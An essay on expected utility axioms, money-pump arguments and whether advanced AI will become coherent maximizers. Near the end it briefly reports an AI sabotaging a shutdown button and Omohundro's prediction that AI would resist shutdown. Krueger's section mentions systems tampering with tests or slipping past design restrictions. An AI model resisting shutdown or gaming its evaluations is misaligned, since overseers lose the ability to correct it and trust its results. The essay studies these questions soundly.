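# Could advanced artificial minds break the rules of rational choice?

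## Expected utility, its axioms and the ways a mind can depart from them

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. The agent assigns each possible outcome a value, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the largest total. Economists and game theorists commonly assume that people and firms behave this way, and researchers trying to predict the behaviour of advanced artificial intelligence have borrowed the assumption. It is an open question whether advanced artificial minds will fit the theory, or could depart from it and still be good at what they do.

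Much reasoning about AI risk depends on whether advanced artificial minds would follow the rules of rational choice. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined the argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will all find survival, resources and influence useful. To make the argument precise, he assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption", and also the standard one in AI safety research. An expected-utility maximizer has one fixed ranking of the situations it could move into, so its choice between two of them does not depend on what other options it has or on what it did earlier. Anyone who knows the ranking can work out the choice. If a mind has no such ranking, its choices can't be predicted this way.

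In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) asked an audience of mathematicians why we should expect agents to behave like this at all. To answer that, we first need to know exactly what the model requires.

### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

A preference compares two options. A ≽ B means that an agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent (A ~ B) when both hold.

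Economists often treat a preference as just a disposition to choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. This difference is a problem when studying artificial systems, because it is far easier to record what a system chooses than to find out whether any judgement explains the choice.

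An outcome is a description of how the world turns out that captures everything the agent cares about, as Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines it. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with three prizes: a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. The expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

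EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u is the agent's utility function. If utility simply equals dollars, the example comes to 50 + 90 + 40 = 180. But utility need not track dollars one for one. For an agent whose utility is the square root of the money, the lottery is worth about 13.02, a little less than the square root of 170, so this agent would rather have $170 for certain. It is cautious about money and it still maximizes expected utility.

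An agent's ordering of outcomes does not determine the numbers needed to calculate expected utility. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, we could just as well number the top outcome 10 instead of 5, and the second gamble would then have the higher average, 5 against 3.

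Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, solved this problem by asking about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates their method with three holidays, of which you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. You are asked what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would be exactly as good to you as a certain trip to Bangkok. If your answer is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

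### The four axioms and what follows from them

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) identified four conditions, called axioms, that an agent's preferences over lotteries must meet for some utility function to describe them. Below, {A, p; C, 1 − p} is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two options:

For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

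It is easy to accept that a person must either prefer one of two investment portfolios or consider them equally good. This is much less obvious in the Stanford Encyclopedia's hard case, where either two more people in the world learn to read or two more people live to the age of sixty. Someone might have no view about which is better and also deny that the two are equally good.

Transitivity requires the comparisons to line up:

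If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A car buyer could violate transitivity by attending to a different feature in each comparison. She prefers B to A because it is faster, C to B because it is safer, and A to C because it looks better. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason why transitivity must hold in a case like this. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means, and that if the comparison really changes how a car strikes the buyer, the description of the option should include that effect.

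Continuity concerns extreme outcomes:

If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that B ~ {A, p; C, 1 − p}.

Let A be an extra $10, B your present situation and C your death. Many people feel that no odds would persuade them to risk their lives for $10. Yet most of them would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the very small chance of being killed by a car. So they accept the gamble when p is close enough to 1.

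Independence lets the agent ignore whatever two lotteries have in common:

A ≽ B if and only if {A, p; C, 1 − p} ≽ {B, p; C, 1 − p}, for any C and any p above 0.

If you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer a voucher for tea on heads and water on tails to a voucher for coffee on heads and water on tails, because the water is the same with both. Many people's choices violate this principle in pairs of money lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s, even though the principle sounds harmless.

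By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. Logicians and economists call this type of result a representation theorem.

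The three holidays show why it works. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in one order, with Cardiff at the top and Amsterdam at the bottom. Continuity guarantees that some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok to the agent, and the chance of Cardiff in that gamble, 3/4, serves as Bangkok's utility. Suppose a new lottery gives even chances of Bangkok and Amsterdam. Independence implies that the agent is indifferent if we replace the Bangkok prize with its matching gamble. Provided the agent handles gambles within gambles by the ordinary laws of probability, it now faces a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. This 3/8 is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery over these cities reduces to some chance of Cardiff in the same way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the bigger chance.

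This theorem takes the probabilities as given, which is more reasonable for a raffle than for a mountaineer's guess about the weather. Leonard Savage (1954) considered acts whose results depend on unknown states of the world. He proved that preferences satisfying his longer list of axioms determine both a utility function and a unique probability function that represents the agent's beliefs.

Both theorems show that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the agent behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. They don't show which agents satisfy the axioms. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, stresses that neither theorem refers to exploitation or loss, even though writers on AI have often cited them as proof that violating the axioms will make an agent lose things it values. The theorems also don't specify how an agent makes its choices, so a mind that satisfies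 the axioms may not have a utility function written down anywhere inside it.

Whether an agent counts as coherent also depends on how the outcomes are described. AI Impacts points out in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) that any history of behaviour maximizes some utility function, namely one that rates exactly that history above all others. Even a robot that lies on the floor twitching maximizes utility in this sense. Calling an agent coherent is therefore informative only if we specify the outcomes over which its choices can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Gustafsson limits the descriptions by counting two outcomes as different only where an agent could rationally care about the difference.

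### The money pump

The best-known argument for satisfying the axioms concerns cyclic preferences, which break transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and holds each preference strongly enough to pay $1 to act on it. The agent starts with A, and a trader offers it C in return for A and $1. It accepts, because it prefers C to A. For the same reason, it then pays $1 to trade C for B, and another $1 to trade B for A. The agent now has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

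Preferences like these need not be silly. Gustafsson imagines a new professor in 1955 whose dean offers him three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor chooses the more prestigious post when the salaries are close and the better-paid one when they are far apart. So he prefers assistant to full, associate to assistant, and full to associate. If he pays $20 for each swap, three swaps cost him $60 and return him to the contract he started with. Limited senses can produce the same pattern. A coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar may choose the less sugary of any two cups that differ by that much, yet prefer three lumps to one.

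The agent in the trading example followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available plan does better in at least one case and never does worse, by the agent's own preferences. Here the better plan was to refuse every trade, which would have left the agent with A and its $3. The agent itself prefers A with $3 to A without it, so this judgment doesn't depend on an outside standard.

An obvious reply is that a clever agent would foresee this, and Gustafsson agrees that it would, at least in the simple version. An agent that knows about all three offers can reason backwards from the last one. Once it held B, it would pay to get A back, so accepting the second trade would leave it with A and $3 less. It would rather pay $1 and stop at C, so it makes the first trade and refuses the second. It ends up with something it prefers to A, at a price it was willing to pay.

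Gustafsson then rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The agent again starts with A. The trader first offers to end the dealing and leave the agent with A in return for a small payment. If the agent declines, the trader offers B for A, which would also end the dealing. If the agent declines again, the last offer is C for A. Reasoning backwards, the agent knows it would accept C at the end, so at the second step it is choosing between B and C, and it would take B. The opening choice is therefore between A minus the small payment and B. The agent prefers A to B by enough to justify the small payment, so it pays, even though it could have kept A for nothing by declining all three offers.

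This is a much better argument, because the agent loses even though it knows the whole set-up in advance. It assumes that only the options still available should guide each choice, and an agent that could commit to a plan at the outset would not reason this way. It also concerns cyclic preferences in particular, so we can conclude little from it alone about an agent that cannot compare two options or that refuses certain gambles at any odds. Thornley points out that philosophers use money pumps to argue that rationality *requires* an agent to satisfy an axiom, whereas the coherence argument about AI depends on the different claim that advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy it.

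### Five things that people call non-rational

A mind is non-rational, in the technical sense, when its choices are not coherent over the stated outcomes. Such a mind could still be extremely capable. The term covers several conditions that have little in common, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

A mind may violate one axiom in a stable way, following a rule that an observer could learn but that does not fit the expected utility formula. Incomplete preferences are the simplest case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) describes a person choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security and no political freedom. The person may prefer neither, and slightly higher wages abroad may leave them just as torn. This is a preferential gap rather than indifference, because if the person were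 indifferent, any small improvement to one option would settle the choice. The gap can last indefinitely without the person being confused about anything.

Random inconsistency is a different problem, in which a system gives different answers to the same question with no pattern behind the change. Variation alone is weak evidence of it, because an agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 can pick either one without breaking any axiom. Thornley suggests adding a dollar to one pot, since an indifferent agent will then take the $11 every time. If a system that wants money still sometimes takes the $10, its choices are failing to reflect its preferences. The emigrant's choices might vary as well, but only between the two countries. Offered the same foreign country at two different wages, they would take the higher wage every time. If the errors are only noise, one can reduce them by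 asking many times and taking the most common answer. This would not remove a preferential gap, because there is no underlying preference for the repeated answers to reveal.

Some inconsistency comes from limited computation. Levine sees a serious drawback in the classical picture because it assumes unlimited computing power, enough to update beliefs perfectly and to search an exponentially large space of possible futures. Thirty yes-or-no decisions already allow more than a billion different plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which even knowing what you want takes a lot of computation. An agent might prefer road networks that a travelling salesperson can tour for less than a certain cost, and checking whether a large network qualifies is notoriously hard. Such an agent would sometimes rank two networks wrongly even though its goal never changed. For human beings, Zhi-Xuan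 and colleagues recommend an approach called resource rationality, which explains many apparent errors as a sensible use of limited mental resources. Habits, for instance, save people the effort of planning. The same reasoning should carry over to machines, and one could test this by giving a system more time to think, which ought to reduce this type of inconsistency.

A mind can also have different preferences in different contexts or roles. AI Impacts compares this to two people who want to go to different places and keep taking over the driving from each other. Each driver is consistent, but the car makes little progress. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are a concrete example because a few words of instruction can change the role they play. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave one such model choices between a sure payment and a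 gamble. When the prompt cast it as fearful, it almost never gambled. When the prompt cast it as angry, it gambled more, even where the gamble was worth less on average than the sure payment. The researchers consider two explanations, which also apply to emotional people. The emotion may make the choices less consistent, or it may replace one consistent set of preferences with another. If the second explanation is right, each role could satisfy every axiom, but no single scale of value would fit the system as a whole.

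Finally, a thing may have no preferences. A pocket calculator does not want the right answer, and Levine accepts that any goal in using a calculator or compiler belongs to the human operator. The axioms are conditions on preferences, so they do not apply to a calculator. A calculator also cannot follow a dominated strategy, because it does not prefer any outcome to another. AI Impacts therefore limits coherence arguments to entities with preferences that their own choices might thwart. It is hard to settle how much of an advanced AI system has such preferences, partly because agency seems to come in degrees. Levine's scale runs from a thermostat through a chess engine to a human being who chooses and revises their own goals, and he notes that nobody has yet defined exactly what increases along it.

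### Alien goals

Wanting something bizarre is different from any of these five conditions. The stock example in the AI literature is the paperclip maximizer, which Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003. This imaginary agent's only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, and it would take apart a hospital for the steel. Its preferences are nevertheless coherent. If the utility of an outcome is the number of paperclips in it, the agent can compare any two outcomes, treats probabilities exactly as the formula requires, and never has circular preferences, so a trader with three contracts could not make money from it.

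The standard model covers such an agent because the theory is not about which goals are worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it a "minimal account of rationality" because it leaves aside which desires are appropriate. Tarsney makes a similar point about machines, noting that expected-utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. The model is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that high intelligence does not bring any particular final goals with it. If that thesis is right, a very intelligent agent might care about nothing we care about, and we could still predict a fair amount of what it would do from its utility function. Conversely, an assistant that wants only kind and ordinary things could have cyclic preferences among them, which someone could exploit to take its money through a series of trades.

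It can be hard for an observer to tell whether a machine is inconsistent or just has strange goals. Suppose a machine turns staples into paperclips on even days and turns them back on odd days. If the outcomes are the stocks of staples and paperclips at the end of the week, the machine wastes energy undoing its own work. If the outcomes are complete records of what happened each day, it may be consistently pursuing a very odd goal. The observer therefore has to fix the outcomes before asking whether the machine is coherent. Someone who keeps adding detail to the outcomes until every action fits can call any machine coherent, but this doesn't help them predict what it will do next.

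## The case that capable minds will become expected-utility maximizers

A patient trader could drain the money of an agent with cyclic preferences, but the agent may never meet one. Anyone who expects advanced AI to be coherent therefore also needs a reason to think that something will find and remove such weaknesses. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving AI, offered one in 2007 and 2008, and later versions of the coherence argument build on it.

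### Omohundro's self-improving machine

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that machines that rewrite themselves become more predictable, because self-improvement leads them to converge on the design that von Neumann's work on economics describes.

In a talk the same year, Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, admitted a weakness in the usual argument for this conclusion. Von Neumann and Savage began with axioms that they thought a rational person should accept, and it is hard to argue that an AI that "evolved in some complicated way" must obey them. Omohundro began instead with the space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) that a system needs to do anything it wants. He calls anything that uses up these resources with no benefit, by the system's own standards, a vulnerability. For instance, an agent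 with cyclic preferences about which city to be in will waste fuel driving in circles. Other vulnerabilities involve uncertainty, as when a bookmaker offers an agent several bets that it is happy to accept but that together lose it money wherever the roulette ball lands. Omohundro claims as a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave like the rational agent of economics, with a utility function and a set of probabilities.

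Omohundro illustrated the difference between animals and machines with a bird he saw when he was younger. It mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. Its ancestors had not encountered car bumpers, so natural selection had no chance to remove the mistake. A self-improving machine could examine its own design and repair vulnerabilities before anything exposed them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) added the important condition that the machine has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

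Omohundro (2008) used the word "drives" for tendencies that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to represent goals as a utility function. A machine that expects its later versions to make further changes has a reason to do this, because a later version could easily damage a goal buried in a complicated algorithm. This claim goes further than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows only that a coherent agent behaves *as if* it had a utility function.

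### Losses without a trader

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the argument without needing a cunning opponent. He describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who has a budget of $100 million and only wants to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one child. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could swap them, save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. Once he has made every such improvement, his choices will look as if he puts a consistent price on a life, even if he never thinks of a price or would be offended by the idea. There are some complications with options too big for what remains of his budget.

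The example assumes that Robert has one thing to maximize, so Yudkowsky also gives a case with two. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades all eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three fewer apples than she started with. If she likes apples at all, she would have done better by not trading, however much she likes oranges. According to Yudkowsky, if no consistent exchange rates could explain someone's trades, some other set of trades would have left them with more.

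Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems, but he replies that we may not be able to spot the failures. If a problem is so hard that a powerful machine's choices go in circles, he argues, it will also be too hard for us to see the circles, so the machine will still look coherent to us. This appearance of coherence would be enough for many forecasts, but the argument assumes that the machine has a reason to fix any inconsistency we can see. A harmless inconsistent habit could be obvious to everyone and still last forever, because the machine would gain nothing by removing it.

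### The argument step by step

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, separates the argument into premises. With the intermediate steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms would accept some series of trades that gives it a guaranteed loss.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not accept such trades.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI will satisfy the four axioms.
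4. Any agent that satisfies the four axioms behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility.
5. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it were maximizing expected utility.
6. Knowing this helps us predict what it will do.

Step 4 is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which is not in dispute. Bales thinks the claims about guaranteed losses and about what AI will avoid are too strong. He also questions whether the conclusion is informative, because any behaviour can be described as maximizing some utility function.

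### How much the money pumps establish

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* argues at book length that violating the axioms is irrational because of the losses it allows. It defends completeness first, using a money pump whose assumptions critics reject, and its later arguments rely on completeness.

An agent violates transitivity if it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, but does not find A at least as good as C. If the agent can compare every pair of options, it must strictly prefer C to A, and a trader can then get it to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves it back with A. If its preferences are incomplete, it may not rank A and C at all, and then there is no such cycle.

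Some steps of the circle may be ties, as with the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar. The trader can get past them with small payments. Say the agent is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but would pay $1 to have C rather than A. It starts with C. The trader offers it B and 10 cents for C, then A and 10 cents for B. The agent accepts both offers, since each gives it 10 cents and an item it likes as much as the one it gives up. It then pays $1 to get C back, and is 80 cents poorer than when it started.

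An agent that violates independence can also be money-pumped. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. These preferences violate independence because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each. The agent starts with a ticket that gives it a 25% chance of $3,000. It pays $1 to exchange this for a ticket that gives it a 25% chance of entering the $4,000 gamble, which makes a 20% chance of $4,000 overall. If that ticket wins, the agent faces the original choice between a certain $3,000 and the gamble, so it pays another $1 to switch back. It ends up with the same 25% chance of $3,000 that it started with, but has paid $1 or $2.

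An agent that looked ahead would keep its first ticket. As with cyclic preferences, the argument against such an agent needs a more careful set-up and the assumption that only the options still available should guide each choice. Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that might be false.

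Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Bales describes the closest thing to one, in which an agent is so afraid of some disaster that no prize could make it accept even the smallest chance of it. The agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of disaster, and the same penny to remove a 1% chance or a 0.01% chance. It gets something it wants for its penny, so the loss is not guaranteed, though the payments may seem excessive. Bales imagines an AI that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and he doubts that adversaries could easily exploit it. Formal models of choice without continuity exist, so one could leave this axiom out of the coherence argument, although a model that permits more behaviour may also be less useful for predicting what an AI will do.

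### Pressure from other agents

Even if every violation left an agent open to loss, something would still have to push AI away from violations. Other agents are one source of pressure. Omohundro points out that adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money, and that competing species do something similar in evolution.

This pressure is weak unless someone is in a position to exploit the AI. As Bales notes, that person would have to know the AI's inconsistent preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. For example, only someone with access to a rare mineral can profit from an AI's cyclic preferences about it. Adversaries usually have easier methods. A fraudster can lie to a perfectly coherent agent, and an investor who understands the stock market better can take its money without finding any flaw in its preferences.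 An AI developer with limited resources might therefore do better to teach the system about finance than to perfect its consistency. However, adversaries might obtain an AI's source code, which could make its preferences easier to exploit than a human's.

Company boards are some evidence that agents can be quite inconsistent and still survive competition. Suppose a board has three members. Alice prefers X to Y to Z, Carol prefers Y to Z to X, and Bob prefers Z to X to Y. Each member is consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Firms under intense commercial pressure still let their boards vote this way. Bales suggests that either these cycles cause little trouble in practice, or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the trouble they cause. The evidence is only suggestive, because a board is not a single mind and may seldom vote on all three pairs.

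### Pressure from within

A machine might also correct itself without waiting for anyone to exploit it. AI Impacts lists four conditions for this. The machine must be able to detect the inconsistency, which is difficult if it only shows up when you compare many preferences at once. The realistic chance of loss must be big enough for the machine to prioritize the problem. The machine must be able to change its own preferences. It must also see the loss as a reason to change them, which is the least obvious of the four conditions.

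If an agent pays to trade an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple, and considers each trade an improvement, it ends up with an apple again but less money. Why should it conclude that the trades were a mistake, rather than that losing money must be good because it is equivalent to three improvements in a row?

Designing a successor raises a similar problem. Bales considers an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is deciding whether to give its successor consistent preferences. A consistent successor can't share all three of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse.

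Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives a more favourable example, an assistant program that wants you to have a gym membership, a better membership and money. It weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, so it gives away your money for nothing. Because it also prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change its policy. Unlike the fruit trader in the puzzle, Grace's assistant treats one of its preferences as firm enough to judge the others by. The desire for resources plays the same role in Omohundro's argument. A mind that steadily wants energy and time can recognize that driving in circles wastes them, even if it is confused about where it wants to live. Self-correction should therefore work best in minds that are already mostly consistent. Grace leaves open whether a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform at all.

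Even if we know that a machine will remove a cycle from its preferences, we can't tell from that alone which preference it will give up. Yudkowsky notes that there are at least six consistent ways to rank three pizza toppings, and any of them would stop an agent from paying for a series of swaps that returns it to the topping it started with.

### Pressure from training and competition

Training can make a machine more consistent even if the machine never thinks about consistency. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, uses the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system. Design mistakes could lead to many deaths, so its designers have a strong motive to optimize it. Bales adds that developers will keep the most capable systems, abandon weaker ones and use AI to improve AI. Owners may also want to correct inconsistencies that the system itself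 sees no reason to fix. In an example from AI Impacts, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI buys you one for $15 because it values red balls differently on Tuesdays.

This is probably the most dependable of the pressures, because it doesn't require an enemy or a machine that studies itself. But it has the same limit as evolution. If a system never meets a cycle of trades during training, nothing penalizes it for accepting one, just as nothing penalized the bird's ancestors for attacking bumpers. Bales therefore prefers the weaker claim that these pressures push AI towards avoiding exploitation, mainly in situations that it is likely to encounter and where the risk is serious.

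More capable minds are not always more consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms that humans violate. This may be because a more intelligent agent notices more differences between situations and forms preferences about them, so it has more preferences to keep consistent.

### Whether there is a threshold

Omohundro's machine already reasons about its own design and future. Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, asks whether a system that does not start out reasoning this way would ever come to do so. Convergent rationality is his name for the idea that AI systems become more rational as they become more capable, where "rational" means something like pursuing goals by whatever actions would achieve them.

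Krueger considers a program that learns to classify examples. It usually can't reach 100% accuracy, because some examples are ambiguous. If the program wanted accuracy the way a chess player wants to win, it would try to tamper with the test, for instance by replacing all the examples with ones of a single type. In his experience, typical learning programs get better at labelling without trying to tamper with the test, even when they have the opportunity.

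Krueger compares this to counting. If you start at zero and keep adding one, the numbers get larger, but you never reach ω, the first infinite ordinal number. Self-improvement might have similar limits, so that a system can reach a certain level of rationality only if it started there. If so, Omohundro's argument would apply to machines above the threshold but would not show that other machines will cross it.

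A system could also become an expected-utility maximizer in other ways. Krueger finds it broadly plausible that the simplest way to solve a complex enough task is to create a goal-seeking process and let it solve the task. If so, ordinary training could produce such a process inside a system that nobody designed to have goals. Random changes combined with competition could also carry a system past a limit that it would never cross deliberately. And restrictions that designers impose can fail in unexpected ways. A comment on Krueger's post quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated robot whose controller had no internal memory. The developers believed that the controller sometimes stored information in the position of the robot's arms.

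Abram Demski, another researcher, adds in the comments that a powerful system below the threshold could still help someone build a system above it. He thinks safety plans that depend on AI staying below the threshold need strong evidence that it will. Krueger largely agrees, but would also pursue plans that reduce the risk even if they don't give high confidence of safety.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) concludes that coherence arguments identify an incentive to maximize expected utility but don't guarantee that minds will do so, which fits most of the evidence here. She notes that humans still violate the axioms in Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. But she considers this limited evidence about AI, because well-designed computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that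 long. The arguments alone don't establish whether the incentive is strong or negligible.

Recent experiments with AI systems have not settled whether capable minds will become expected-utility maximizers. Palisade Research reported that an AI sabotaged a shutdown button, and has linked its results to Omohundro's 2008 prediction that AI would resist being turned off. A reader commenting on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, objected that the researcher Neel Nanda had investigated and found that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do. Even clear resistance to shutdown would be weak evidence of coherence, since an agent with cyclic preferences about cities also has to stay switched on to travel between them.

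### When natural selection favours a cycle

Evolution can favor inconsistent choices. In 2007 the biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer argued that choices that violate transitivity can maximize an animal's fitness. In 2014 McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed that an animal that maximizes the rate at which it gains food can also violate transitivity. In their model, the food available now gives the animal information about what will be available soon.

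A simplified example shows how this can produce a cycle. An animal chooses between three foods that take different amounts of time to eat. By looking elsewhere, it could gain one unit of energy per minute if the habitat is poor, or two if it is rich. The real value of each food is its energy minus what the animal could have gained elsewhere in the same time.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Value in a poor habitat | Value in a rich habitat |
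|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Now suppose A and B appear together only in poor habitats, and so do B and C, while A and C appear together only in rich ones. The animal should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It would get less food if it changed one of these choices to remove the cycle.

The natural reply is that the animal was consistent all along, because it cares about its total energy and each choice maximizes that. If we describe the outcomes as amounts of energy instead of types of food, the cycle disappears. Grace makes a similar point about someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They are back where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris.

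This reply seems right about the animal, but it makes the coherence argument harder to use. A money pump only works if the agent ends up with the same thing it started with. If A counts as a different outcome depending on what else was on offer, an agent that gets A back may not have returned to its starting point, so we can't say it lost money for nothing. Gustafsson's rule, that outcomes differ only where an agent could rationally care about the difference, handles the animal well because we know it needs energy. With an unfamiliar machine, we would first have to find out what it cares about. The fuller description also makes prediction harder, because someone who has seen the animal choose A over B and B over C can't predict its choice between A and C without knowing what it believes about its habitat.

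The redescription doesn't protect the animal in a new environment either. If someone puts A and C together in a poor habitat, the animal will take C, worth four units, and leave A, worth six. Anyone who controlled which foods it saw could make it lose two units each time until it learned that the old clue no longer worked.

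## The case that a mind can leave options unranked without loss

An agent can break the axioms by having cyclic preferences, which conflict with one another, or by having too few preferences, so that it neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good. Having too few violates completeness, which the coherence argument needs as much as transitivity. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that such gaps need never lead an agent to follow a dominated strategy. If he is right, a capable mind may have no reason to fill them.

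### How a gap differs from a tie

A preferential gap, such as the emigrant's between two countries, differs from indifference because the agent finds neither option at least as good as the other:

A ⋡ B and B ⋡ A.

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options (a tie) but not to leave them unranked (a gap). A small improvement to one option can show whether the agent has a tie or a gap, as it did with the emigrant's wages. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose the egg. If the dollar leaves you just as torn, you have a gap.

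An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it has to do something when offered two things. Suppose it sometimes takes the egg over the album and sometimes the album over the egg. It also wavers between the album and the egg with a dollar, but it always takes the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. If its wavering showed indifference, the album would have the same utility as both versions of the egg, so the two versions would have the same utility as each other. But the agent always takes the version with the dollar, so no single utility function fits all three patterns of choice.

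A set of utility functions can represent these preferences. One function might rate the album 8, the egg 5 and the egg with a dollar 5.01, while another rates the album 5, the egg 8 and the egg with a dollar 8.01. The agent prefers one option to another only when every function rates it higher, so it prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it and ranks neither against the album. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, showed that removing completeness from a standard list of axioms leads to a similar representation, with a set of expected utilities in place of one. An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore be quite orderly. Some philosophers, including Bradley (2015) in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, also hold that rationality does not require complete preferences.

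### The money pump for completeness

The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and has a gap between the album and each of them. It starts with the egg and the dollar. A trader offers the album for them, and since the agent doesn't prefer what it has to the album, it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept that too. It now has the egg without the dollar, when it could have kept the dollar as well. It knew about both offers from the beginning, so it has followed a dominated strategy. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this case in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his defence of completeness.

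This differs from the money pump for cyclic preferences, where the agent wants to make every trade in the series. Here the agent's preferences permit each trade without recommending it, and refusing either one would prevent the loss. Thornley calls such a pump non-forcing.

He then proposes a rule that always prevents the loss: the agent never chooses an option if it prefers one it has already turned down. When the trader offers A− for B, the agent has already turned down A, which it prefers to A−, so it keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the bare egg to the album. The agent also still has the gap. If it had found the album in the attic and a trader had offered it the bare egg, with no earlier offer, it could have chosen either.

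Thornley proves that, given some assumptions, the rule never forces the agent to take something it likes less, even in a longer series of trades. Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. An agent that looks ahead will go on only if at least one of Y and Z isn't worse than X. Now suppose the rule forbids Y, because Y is worse than X, and leaves the agent with Z, which it likes less than Y. Then Z is worse than X too, because X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, so the agent would not have gone on in the first place. The same reasoning extends to longer series.

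The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. An agent without this knowledge or foresight can still end up with the bare egg, but Thornley would blame the loss on its ignorance, not its preferences. People with complete preferences also miss bargains they don't know about.

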